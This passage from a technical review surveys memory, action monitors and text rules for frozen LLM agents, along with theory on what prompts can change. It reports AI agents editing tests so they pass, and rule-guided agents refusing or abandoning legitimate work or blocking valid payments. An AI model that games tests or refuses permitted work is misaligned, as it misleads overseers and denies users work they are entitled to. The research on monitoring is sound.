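$N$ is the number of times the software has updated this row, so the value is roughly an average of all the estimates so far. The last bracket is the immediate reward $r$ plus the discount factor $\gamma$ times the best value recorded for the next observation $o'$. A search that brings no immediate reward can therefore get credit for the purchase it leads to. The full system applies the same method over several steps.

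When the agent reaches a new page, the software retrieves the most similar rows and shows the model which actions to prefer and which to avoid, along with their values. The model then suggests its own actions and predicts a value for each, and the software carries out the recommended action with the highest predicted value.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a GPT-3.5 model on 100 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, after training on 10 other tasks. With the memory, the model succeeded on 39% of tasks on average, compared with 29% with fixed examples. ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes out its reasoning between actions, reached 36%. But ReAct's results ranged from 30% to 42% depending on the examples in the prompt, so the memory's lead over it is within that range of variation. On 70 navigation tasks in a how-to app, the memory raised success from 90% to 93%.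 Removing the actions to avoid from the memory lowered success to 81%, which suggests that the record of failures mattered more there than the record of successes. Performance levelled off quickly during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt had room for too few records.

*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes MACLA, which keeps statistics on whole procedures. A frozen Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, cuts trajectories into procedures, each with a goal, preconditions, steps and an expected result. The software then counts how often each procedure succeeds and fails.

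Raw success rates are misleading when the counts are small, since a procedure that has worked once in one trial has a rate of 100%. MACLA therefore treats the true success rate $\rho$ as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to spread belief over the numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that every rate is equally likely at the start, which is the distribution Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. After 7 successes and 2 failures,

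$$\rho \sim \text{Beta}(8, 3), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\rho] = \frac{8}{8+3} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

The raw rate is $7/9$, or 0.78. The procedure with one success in one trial gets $2/3$, so it now ranks below the better-tested one. The distribution's standard deviation, 0.13 in this example, measures the uncertainty. Forouzandeh and colleagues state that their procedures reached standard deviations below 0.05 once the two numbers added up to more than 30. However, a total of 30 at a 75% success rate gives a standard deviation of about 0.08.

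To choose a procedure, MACLA calculates an expected utility for each candidate:

$$\text{EU} = \text{Rel}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,R_{\max} \;-\; \text{Risk}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,C_{\text{fail}} \;+\; \lambda H$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the parameters of the Beta distribution. Rel measures how well the procedure fits the present situation, and Risk is the share of its past failures that happened in similar situations. $R_{\max}$ is the reward for success, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the penalty for failure. $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 for an untried procedure and falls below 0 as evidence builds up, so the last term favours procedures with little evidence.

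The procedure with 7 successes and 2 failures scores $0.655 - 0.027 - 0.068 = 0.560$, using the published settings $C_{\text{fail}} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a reward of 1, and invented values of 0.9 for fit (Rel) and 0.2 for Risk. An untried procedure that fits equally well scores 0.450. If the tested procedure's fit were only 0.6, it would score 0.341 and MACLA would pick the untried one. When no candidate scores above a set threshold, the model acts without a procedure.

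Forouzandeh and colleagues report results on four benchmarks. InterCodeSQL tests database queries, and TravelPlanner tests itineraries that must stay within a budget and other limits. Iterative step-level process refinement (IPR) trains the weights of the same Llama model. All scores are out of 100.

| | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | TravelPlanner | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
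| Llama-2-7B alone | 17.9 | 4.0 | – | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 63.2 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 42.9 | 38.1 |
| Llama-2-7B trained with IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | – | 70.3 | 74.7 |
| Llama-2-7B with MACLA | 70.2 | 59.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 90.3 |

MACLA is far ahead on ALFWorld's household tasks, but training the weights works slightly better for shopping and database queries. The published averages, 78.1 for MACLA and 69.4 for IPR, exaggerate the gap because only MACLA's includes TravelPlanner. MACLA averages 76.8 on the benchmarks they share. Forouzandeh and colleagues also took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so part of the gap may come from differences in set-up. They think MACLA is weak on database queries because its procedures do not transfer, since a query written for one database names columns that another does not have.

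### Checking actions before they run

Grading finished work comes too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent a payment. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking actions beforehand because an agent can recover from the refusal of a valid action, but may not recover from a wrong action that took effect unnoticed. Its verifier checks only whether the system can carry out the action as written, validly and unambiguously, and not whether the intended change is the right one.

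A rule check can learn from failures too. The system in *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), built for agents running on GPT-5, starts with rules for recognising incidents, such as a sensitive file being copied into an unprotected folder. After each tool call that could cause such an incident, the agent checks whether one has happened. If so, it repairs what it can, stops the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. In later tasks, it checks every plan against the rules it has written before any tool runs.

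Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on agents that write code, control a simulated household or use a browser. AIR detected 729 of 757 incidents (96%), and its new rules kept 716 of the 757 (95%) from happening again. It raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, 50 in the household and 35 in the browser, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 tasks for unrelated reasons. A false alarm here means that AIR flagged a safe task as an incident, not that a new rule blocked legitimate work. The checks made the safe household tasks take 44% longer.

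People wrote the incident rules for those tests. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, detection was 85% for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of its rules were too narrow, like one that named a metal fork in a microwave and missed other dangerous objects. Others were so broad that they were likely to cause false alarms.

A bad rule does more harm when software enforces it without judgment. NOMOS (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules, then applies the rules to each tool call without a model. In one early version, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. Those checks cover only a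 rule's structure, so Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over recorded runs. They found a development-stage rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in runs that had completed their task.

In simulated customer service, the finished rules cut the share of data-changing calls that violated policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made about as many compliant calls with the rules (113) as without them (119), which suggests that the rules mostly removed bad calls. In the shop, compliant calls rose from 423 to 542, perhaps because the agent found a permitted way to continue after a refusal. Task success rose or held steady in both. On a separate set of banking tasks, the rules blocked a legitimate bill payment because they allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before, and this account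 number appeared only in the bill.

Rules can also go into the context as advice. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents' failures and showed the relevant ones to Claude Haiku 4.5 without enforcing them. The agent attempted 100 new tasks three times each, and every task contained a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the rules, the share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as editing a test to make it pass, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of fully successful runs rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it had never done without the rules. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, so their judgments may have been biased.

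*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model to judge whether an action should run now and blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more mistakes but also blocks more good actions, and any check that produces a score has this tradeoff. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so one that suits file deletion will be too cautious for reading a web page.

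### Filtering and adding

A monitor that only accepts or rejects can be written as a formula. Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the base policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $q(a)$ be the probability that the monitor accepts it. If the agent keeps trying under the same conditions until the monitor accepts something, the result is

$$\pi_{\text{sel}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,q(a)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,q(b)}$$

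The monitor can raise the probability of a good action by removing bad ones, but an action with probability 0 stays at 0. It also cannot change the relative probability of two actions that it accepts equally often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model playing chess makes an illegal move 30% of the time, a weak legal move 50% and a strong one 20%. A perfect legality check raises the probability of a strong move to $0.20/0.70$, or about 29%, but leaves the ratio of weak to strong moves unchanged.

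Such filtering can still help a lot. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, found that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition. They had the same model write a program to check its moves and revise it whenever it made a mistake in a game. In new test runs of 145 text games, every move was legal. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checker won 56% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%. Pro had no checker, so the comparison does not show that Flash had become the better strategist.

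In another version, the program chose the moves itself without calling the model during the game, so the probabilities of Flash's moves no longer limited the result. On 16 one-player games, it earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.745 for Flash with the checker and 0.673 for Flash alone. Flash had written the program, but only over an average of 89 rounds of revision, using feedback from the games on legal moves and rewards.

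The zeros in MACLA's results have a similar explanation. Llama-2-7B alone completed none of the ALFWorld tasks, so choosing among its unaided attempts could not have raised its success rate to 90%. When Forouzandeh and colleagues removed the Beta scores but kept the procedures, the system still completed 81% of the unseen tasks. Most of the improvement therefore came from parts of the system other than the scores, mainly the procedures, which the model had extracted from 2,851 training trajectories. The model is unlikely to have produced the successful trajectories itself, since it completed no tasks alone.

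A monitor that selects among the agent's attempts only reweights what the base policy already produces. It adds something new only when it supplies an action or information of its own. Even a rejection can carry information. The agent writing the charging brief was told to cover "named-operator economics", but the requirement that the figure come from an annual or quarterly report was only in the grader's rubric. The agent learned of it from the grader's complaints. Such information reaches the model as text in its context, just as a stored lesson does, so its value depends on what the frozen model can do with it.

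## What can text in the context change about a frozen model, and what can it not?

A frozen model must act on a written lesson using weights that nobody has adjusted for the task. Theorists have studied what text alone can make such a model do, and some of their results seem to contradict each other. There is a transformer that can compute anything a computer can if given the right prompt, but certain other transformers cannot be taught some tasks with only two examples by any prompt. These theorems are of limited relevance to the model inside a company's coding agent. Experiments that compare giving a model the same material in its context with training it on that material are more relevant.

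### A prompt as a program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer with fixed weights can compute any function a computer could in principle compute, given the right prompt. Each function needs only one prompt, which works for every input.

The researchers designed this transformer by hand as an interpreter, which carries out a program written in its input. The programming language works on two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. It has seven kinds of instruction: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump to another line if the current cell holds 0, jump if it holds 1, and halt. A five-line program is enough to invert the current cell:

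1. If the cell holds 1, jump to line 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

The prompt contains a program of this kind. The transformer writes down each step it takes and works out the state of the tapes from this record. A computation that takes $t$ steps on a standard theoretical computer needs on the order of $t \log t$ written steps.

The proof assumes that the transformer has room to write all those steps. Without them, a transformer cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds its results. It uses hardmax attention, which can put all of a token's attention on the one earlier token that matches best. Real language models generally use softmax attention, which always spreads some attention over every token they read. Most importantly, nobody trained this transformer. The theorem shows that the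 architecture permits a fully programmable model, but leaves open whether training on human text ever produces one.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Other theorists have studied prompt tuning, in which an algorithm searches for the best soft prompt by adjusting numbers. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Ordinary text is a special case, since the model converts each word into a vector before processing it. So if no soft prompt can get a frozen model to perform a task, no written lesson can either.

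Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, proved one positive and one negative result. The positive result is about functions whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. For any such rate and any margin of error, a single transformer can be built that imitates every one of these functions within that margin when given the right soft prompt.

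The method uses the prompt as an index. Suppose a function takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another, and rounding leaves ten possible inputs and ten possible outputs. There are then $10^{10}$ possible functions, and a prompt of ten digits, one per token, can identify any of them. The transformer only has to look up that function. As in the proof of Turing completeness, the theorists chose the weights to make this work.

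The negative result concerns transformers with a single layer. For the last token of an input, the attention part of the layer computes a weighted average of vectors that come from the tokens it reads. Consider two inputs that end in the same token, and suppose, with invented numbers, that this average is $a_1 = (0, 0)$ for one input and $a_2 = (0, 1)$ for the other. A prompt adds more vectors to the average. Taken alone, these have an average $p$ that depends only on the prompt and the shared last token, so $p$ is the same for both inputs. With the prompt in place, the result for input $i$ is

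$$(1 - w_i)\,a_i + w_i\,p, \qquad 0 < w_i < 1$$

The prompt thus moves both points in a straight line towards $p$. Suppose the task is to move each point one unit to the right, to $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Then $p$ has to lie on the horizontal line at height 0 to move the first point correctly, and on the horizontal line at height 1 to move the second. No point lies on both lines, so no prompt can do the task. A longer prompt may change $p$ and the weights $w_i$, but $p$ will still be a single point.

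Training solves the task by changing a single vector. After attention, a feed-forward layer processes each token separately and adds the same vector, called the bias, to each one. If this layer otherwise leaves its input unchanged, setting the bias to $(1, 0)$ moves both points one unit to the right.

Dherin and colleagues derived an identity by which any context has the same effect on a transformer block as some correction to its weights. The reverse does not hold, because many weight changes, such as the new bias in this example, have no matching context.

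The full proof uses more dimensions, because a real feed-forward layer can map several points to the same output. It assumes that this does not happen too often and that the attention matrices have full rank, meaning they do not collapse any dimension of their input. Wang and colleagues also tested the result on three datasets of two examples each. Beyond a certain length, adding prompt tokens no longer reduced the error, whereas training the feed-forward layer brought it almost to zero.

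The full-rank assumption is unrealistic. In BERT-base, a widely used 2018 model, one of these matrices typically has rank 64 in a space of 768 dimensions, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. They proved a similar limit without the assumption, but again only for one layer. Current models have dozens of layers, and later layers can process the moved points further. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their two-example proof extends to deeper models. Their result for several layers applies only if every attention and feed-forward block shrinks the differences between its inputs.

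### How much a prompt can hold

The limit that Meyer and colleagues proved for deep transformers is on how much a prompt can specify. The idea is easiest to see with ordinary text and answers that follow no pattern, such as passwords. Suppose a prompt must make a model return the right password for each of $k$ accounts, and each password is $m$ tokens long. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^{n}$ prompts of length $n$ and $V^{km}$ possible sets of passwords. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, each prompt can produce only one set, so covering every possible set requires $n \ge km$. A 100-token prompt therefore cannot guarantee more than 20 five-token passwords, however good the model is.

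Soft prompts need a subtler argument, because there are infinitely many of them. Meyer and colleagues use the fact that a transformer's output can change only so fast as its input changes, if the vectors have a limited size. Two prompts that are nearly identical therefore give nearly identical outputs, and only clearly different prompts count. The number of input-output pairs that a prompt of length $m_p$ can reliably hold is then at most

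$$k \le C\,\frac{m_p}{m}$$

where $C$ depends on the transformer and on the precision required. Beyond this limit, the share of answer sets that any prompt can produce falls exponentially. The result holds for every transformer of the usual kind, whether or not anyone has trained it.

The limit on how much text fits in the context matters for a memory store full of arbitrary facts, such as customer numbers, but hardly for a rule like "run the lock command before submitting". Those six words can correct thousands of different submissions without containing the correct outputs, because the model already knows how to run a command.

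Meyer and colleagues also proved that the number of pairs has a ceiling at any prompt length. The ceiling is too high to explain why models perform worse as their context grows, although they present the result as the first formal proof of that observation. By their formula, the ceiling is roughly $(2Lr)^d$ pairs or more, where $L$ limits how fast the output can change, $r$ is the largest size of a token's vector and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With $d = 768$, as in BERT-base, and $2Lr$ as low as 10, the ceiling is about $10^{768}$, whereas real models get worse with contexts of thousands of tokens.

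### When a long prompt drowns out the query

The most recent of these results, from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, deals directly with ordinary text. They study a transformer with softmax attention and fixed weights that gets one prompt for all the queries in a task. The prompt's length can grow as any fixed power of the answer's length, and the answers can be any length. They measure success by a loss that is 0 when the model is certain of every correct answer and rises as those answers become less probable. They prove that for some queries, no such transformer can reach a low loss on every possible set of answers.

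Two queries of equal length are enough for the proof. Suppose their correct answers are long reports, identical except for the last word, which is "yes" for the first query and "no" for the second.

A short prompt can fail to produce a particular report because no short prompt makes that report probable enough. Such reports exist because there are only finitely many short prompts, and each can make only a limited number of texts probable, since the probabilities of all texts add up to at most 1.

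A long prompt fails at the last word. By then the model is reading the long prompt, the short query and the long report, and only the query differs between the two cases. Softmax attention spreads over all of this text, so the query's share of it shrinks towards zero as the rest grows. The model ends up with almost the same probabilities for the last word in both cases. But "yes" and "no" cannot both be probable in the same place. If $p$ is the probability of "yes" after the first query and $q$ the probability of "no" after the second, then $p + q$ is barely more than 1. Yu and colleagues allow a margin and use 1.1. The best possible split is then 0.55 each, so the average loss is at least

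$$-\ln 0.55 \approx 0.60$$

A still longer prompt would only reduce the query's share further.

The proof depends on answers of unlimited length. Yu and colleagues show that if answers have a maximum length, someone who knows the queries in advance can design a transformer that a prompt can steer to any set of answers. They also find that a prompt much shorter than a long answer has little influence on the answer's later parts, and a much longer one can hide the query, but some transformers avoid both problems when the prompt's length stays in proportion to the answer's. They therefore advise users to keep the two lengths in proportion. This is weak guidance for anyone writing lessons, because the theorems describe what happens as lengths grow without limit, and the supporting experiments are small.

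### Why the theorems agree, and what they leave open

Qiu and colleagues proved that one particular transformer can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' proof that every softmax transformer fails on some task, because Qiu's transformer uses hardmax attention, which can give a single word of the query full weight however much text surrounds it. Qiu's transformer also writes out its working before it answers, while Yu and colleagues require the exact answer straight after the query.

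The results on prompt tuning are consistent too. The universal transformer of Wang and colleagues has many layers, so the limit for a single layer does not apply to it. It stays within the limit on quantity, since the prompt in the ten-input example needed ten tokens to specify ten outputs and would need more for a finer grid.

We cannot predict from these results whether a particular lesson will help a particular model. The positive theorems concern impractical transformers. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one published construction would need a prompt with more than $10^{10^{640}}$ numbers to memorise two pairs of two tokens each, while the universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. The negative theorems show that some difficult task exists, but companies rarely need a model to reproduce arbitrary answers of unlimited length.

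A good prompt may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length can reach a given loss is NP-complete, so no known method solves the hardest cases efficiently.

Their generalisation bound limits the difference between a prompt's success rate on the tasks used to choose it and its success rate on new tasks of the same kind. For a lesson of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, keeping the difference below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes almost 900,000 tasks. ReasoningBank wrote each lesson after a single attempt, and the lessons still helped on later tasks. The bound is so cautious because it has to cover every text of that length, including nonsense that happens to work on the tasks used to choose the prompt, whereas a model is more likely to write a lesson that makes sense.

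### The same material in the context and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested whether text in the context can replace training. They gave the same documents to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways. They fine-tuned one copy on the documents, then asked it questions without showing it the documents again. They left another copy's weights unchanged and put the documents in its context. The documents described fictional people or used nonsense words, so the model could not have learned the answers in pre-training. The researchers graded each answer by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the correct statement and to wrong ones.

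The largest difference came from questions about fictional celebrities. For some of them, the training sentences always gave the name before the description, such as that Daphne Barrington directed the film "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and asked the model to pick the name from four options. With the training sentences in its context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost never right, although guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to favour other celebrities, whose names had sometimes come after their descriptions.

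Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on 100 nonsense comparisons. For example, the model read that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In a third test, the model had to combine two statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance on this test, and context did much better than fine-tuning.

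The largest dataset was closer to real documentation. It had 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships between them but invented words for everything. Putting the articles in context worked better overall than fine-tuning on them, though by less than with the celebrities. The advantage almost disappeared when the articles gave only the larger group a category belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else from that. When Lampinen and colleagues tested context on their largest datasets, they had to leave out seven eighths of the documents because longer contexts confused the model, whereas the fine-tuned model was trained on all of them.

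Fine-tuning handled some reversals in this dataset, although it had failed to do so with the celebrities. One article might state that birds include eagles, and another that eagles have wings. The second fact gave the model another way to connect eagles with birds.

A preliminary experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. The model had to apply invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, in combinations it had not seen. Context again did better than fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples.

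Much of the gap closed when Lampinen and colleagues added inferences to the training data. They had a model read the documents in its context and write down what followed from them, including reversed statements and links between documents. A model fine-tuned on the larger set matched the one with the documents in its context on the celebrities, and often beat it on the articles. Fine-tuning had done badly partly because the original documents did not spell out their consequences, which a model can work out while it reads. These results are a good reason to try context first when there is little material, but not to expect fine-tuning to keep doing worse once the data is well prepared.

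The experiments used a model from 2024, and the questions were mostly about facts. The model with documents in its context also never had to search for them, so its task was easier than that of a wrapper that has to retrieve five lessons out of a thousand.

### What training can add to text the model already reads

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, offer a way to measure both methods on one scale. They express the value of some material in bits, according to how much it raises the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Each doubling is worth one bit. For a question $Q$ and whatever record $Z$ the model keeps of the material, in its context or in its weights, the average gain is

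$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q; Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P^*_Q \,\|\, p_0) - \mathrm{dec}$$

The first term is the information the record contains about the answer. The second is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as those about the format of answers. Even examples with wrong answers can provide this benefit, because they still show what an answer looks like. The last term, the decoding loss, is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one the record allows.

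If the material fits in the context window, the model has access to all of it, and the only possible loss is the decoding loss. The average gain from fine-tuning on the same material therefore cannot exceed the decoding loss.

In the lock-file example, the rule raised the model's success rate from 30% to 95%, a gain of $\log_2(0.95/0.30) = 1.663$ bits. A success rate of 100% would be a gain of 1.737 bits, so training on the same rule could add at most 0.074 bits. But if the model read the rule and still succeeded only 40% of the time, up to 1.322 bits would remain, and a better-written rule or a change to the weights might recover some of them.

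The formula follows from the definitions of its terms, so it should apply to large models as well as small ones, but there is little evidence about how much large models lose in decoding. The preprint, by two researchers at Hassana Labs, compared context with fine-tuning on one language model, GPT-2 from 2019, and found a decoding loss of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Many of its other tests used models that process images, three-dimensional shapes or tables.

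### Where text is enough

Text in the context works well when it supplies something the model lacks but already knows how to use, and facts are the clearest case. The benchmark *CL-bench* (2026) gives models material they cannot have seen in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or data from which they have to extract a scientific law. According to the paper, the tasks supply new knowledge and the model supplies the reasoning. Models can solve some of the tasks, which shows that they can use new facts immediately, but *CL-bench* still describes learning from context as a bottleneck.

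Sometimes the context only has to show a model which of its stored facts to use. Given the pairs France and Paris, then Japan and Tokyo, a model can continue from Italy to Rome. Rome is not in the prompt, but the pairs show that the answer should be a capital. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang and Lee (2026) studied this kind of recall in a one-layer transformer with a ready-made store of facts. A small amount of fine-tuning taught it to infer the relation from the pairs and look up the answer. The number of training samples it needed grew far more slowly than the number of stored facts.

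Procedures work similarly if the model can perform each step. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a system that extracts written skills from long technical documents and gives them to a model without changing its weights. A procedure can help a lot even when the model always fails without one, as with Llama-2-7B on MACLA's household tasks. The model could already produce the individual actions, such as opening a drawer or picking up an object, and it used the procedures to combine them.

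A lesson can also change which known strategy the model chooses. The shopping agent that answered from the table of recent orders could open the full history but had treated this as unnecessary. The same applies to preferences. Gallego's writing agent could already produce broken grammar and only needed to learn that the reader wanted it. The evidence on preferences, though, comes from comparing agents with and without feedback, and Lampinen and colleagues did not include preferences in their comparison with fine-tuning.

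### Where text runs out

Text is less useful when the model cannot turn it into the right action. A lesson can remind a chess-playing model how castling works, but advice to choose strong moves does not give it the ability to identify them.

A model can know the facts a task needs and lack only a small ability to use them. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports on a model that had learned facts about many subjects from text in which grammatical cues showed what kind of fact came next. Without these cues, the model was poor at inferring the kind of fact from examples in its context, although it knew the facts. After fine-tuning on such examples for some of the subjects, it could also make this inference for subjects left out of the fine-tuning. The facts about those subjects came from the original training, so fine-tuning must have added a way to reach them.

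Another reason complex reasoning is hard to teach through text is that worked examples can be very long. According to *ReasonCACHE* (2026), a single example can take more than 10,000 tokens, so a 200,000-token window would hold fewer than 20 such examples. Performance also tends to level off or fall as the context grows. Developers therefore usually teach such reasoning by changing the weights. *ReasonCACHE* tests a compromise called prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged but trains a set of vectors that the model processes before its input. These vectors are soft prompts in a broad sense. People cannot read or edit them like a written lesson, and they must be trained before the model is deployed.

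It can be hard to tell a missing skill from a bad lesson. If the coding agent ignores a vague rule about dependencies, a more precise one may fix the problem. Moving a store to another model can also change how much it helps, as happened in the swap between Mistral and Claude. This suggests that part of a lesson's value depends on the model that reads it. If a model still fails when given a correct and specific lesson, and can't perform the task's steps separately either, it probably lacks the skill.

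A lesson may completely control a tendency, but only while the model is reading it. Dai and Wang's rules made abnormal behaviour by Claude Haiku 4.5 much rarer but didn't change its weights, so the model will probably return to its old rate on similar tasks whenever the rules are absent. They can be absent because retrieval misses them, the software shortens a long conversation, or someone uses the model without the wrapper.

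Deleting a rule in the middle of a session may not remove its influence. To save computation, a transformer keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, and Chlon and Huang point out that the results for everything after the rule contain information from it. To remove that information, the software has to process the later text again without the rule. Even then, any files the agent wrote while following the rule remain.

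## Can the system work out the right lesson from its own failures?

A person who knows a task can write a correct and specific lesson for a frozen model. A wrapper that learns without supervision has to work out from a failed attempt which decision caused the failure and when else that decision would be a mistake. In a 2026 experiment, two small models won more games with rules written by people, but showed no reliable gain from rules the models had worked out from their own attempts.

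### What a failed attempt leaves open

A pass-or-fail verdict helps little with credit assignment, which means finding the decision that caused an outcome. The verdict carries at most one bit of information, while identifying one step in a 30-step attempt takes $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, and the failure may have had more than one cause. The system has to get the rest from the record of the attempt and from general knowledge.

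In the lock-file example, the right lesson was easy to work out because the build server's error message named the two files that did not match. If the server had returned only "build failed", the record would still have shown that the agent had jumped several versions at once. A model could easily have concluded from this that it should upgrade libraries one version at a time, which is sensible advice but would not have fixed the build.

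Blame is really a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the effect of choosing $a$ over an alternative $a'$ is

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

The record contains evidence only about the action the agent took. To learn what a different action would have done, somebody has to restore the situation and try it, which is possible in a game or a copied repository but not after a payment has gone out. Guessing from the record alone how much an action mattered can be very unreliable. *S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Haiyue Zhang that checked such guesses by replaying ALFWorld's household tasks. Three methods identified the important steps no better than chance: a model acting as judge, the agent's own confidence, and a measure based on how the outcome changes each action's probability.

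Even a writer that finds the right decision still has to choose which situations the lesson applies to. Both "Run the lock command when you upgrade the date library" and "Run the lock command before every submission" fit the failed build. The narrow version would not have helped with the web-request library a week later. The broad one makes the agent run the command even after correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation, and it could cause an error in a repository that has no lock file. The writer can't determine the right scope from the failed attempt, because that depends on tasks the agent has not seen yet.

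People who write rules by hand have the same trouble. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on runtime rules for agents, describes a rule that started exactness checks whenever a task contained a phrase meaning "one per line", and that also fired on a chess task. Another rule, meant to protect databases, at first missed databases that the agent opened from Python. The researchers narrowed several such rules, and retired or replaced broad prompts about verification and optimisation that had done nothing or made results worse.

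### Following a rule and finding one

*From Agent Failures to Text Policies* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tests four stages of learning separately: execution (whether the agent can carry out a useful rule), evidence (whether the record shows which decision mattered), update (whether a model can turn that evidence into a reusable rule) and selection (whether a test on spare tasks keeps good rules and rejects bad ones). A failure at any stage is enough to spoil the result, so the final score cannot show which stage went wrong.

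The agents were Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two open-weight models with about 7 billion weights each. Both played eight kinds of short text game from the TextWorldExpress collection, such as finding a coin, reading a map, sorting objects and obeying "Simon says". In most of the learning tests, a model could write one rule of up to 80 words for each kind of game. The rules were then fixed, and the agent got one attempt at each new game.

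For the execution test, people wrote eight rules of 15 to 38 words, labelled by kind of game. Wins rose from 25 to 33 in 160 games (15.63% to 20.63%). All the extra wins came from five kinds of game, and the other three showed no change. The agents could therefore use good advice, though they still lost about four games in five even with it.

The other tests replaced the human rules with learned ones. Changes are in percentage points, and each test used its own set of games.

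| Source of the rules | Compared with | Change in success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Original instructions | +5.00 | 1.88 to 9.38 |
| Full step-by-step records | Short summaries | +3.75 | 0.00 to 8.12 |
| Full step-by-step records | Original instructions | −1.88 | −5.62 to 1.88 |
| Matched branches | Complete retries | +0.31 | 0.00 to 0.94 |
| Matched branches | Original instructions | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0.00 |
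| GEPA search | Original instructions | +1.25 | −3.13 to 5.63 |

The evidence test compared rules based on two records of the same three practice games. The short record contained the outcome and the last 12 actions, while the full one contained every observation, action and reward. The agents won 16.88% of their games under the original instructions, 11.25% with rules based on the short record, and 15.00% with rules based on the full record. Richer evidence made the rules less harmful, but the agents would still have done at least as well without them.

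Matched branches provide the outcome missing from the comparison between $a$ and $a'$. The software restored a state from a failing game and tried two different actions from it. The 102 extra runs produced 19 comparisons with different outcomes, from which the models wrote seven valid rules. A control set of rules came from 102 complete retries. Over 320 test games, agents with branch rules won one more game than those with retry rules and four fewer than those with the original instructions.

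All four lost games came from one rule, Mistral's for the coin game, which passed the selection test and then cut wins from 5 in 20 to 1 in 20. The test also rejected an arithmetic rule that would have raised wins from 1 to 2. No other rule, including the two others that passed, changed the number of wins. Better selection could therefore have prevented the four losses, but it would have gained at most one game, and a real improvement would have required better rules.

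The comparisons were clearer than the rules drawn from them. A branch can show that going north was better than going south in one room, but a usable rule must also specify when that preference applies. According to Ray and Goyal, the model writing the rules often failed to do this. It copied a detail of the particular game, presented a local result as general advice, or wrote something too vague to affect the next action.

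The rules from the evidence test had similar faults. Of the 32, seven were strategies with a recognisable trigger and an action the agent could carry out. Nine were plausible but too general to help, nine misunderstood the game, five depended on details that would not recur, and two were malformed. One of Mistral's coin rules applied only when a south door was open, and told the agent to take the coin even if there was none in sight. Four of the 16 rules written from full records were usable, compared with three of the 16 written from summaries. One person did the classification and could see which kind of record each rule came from, so the exact counts are less certain than the overall pattern.

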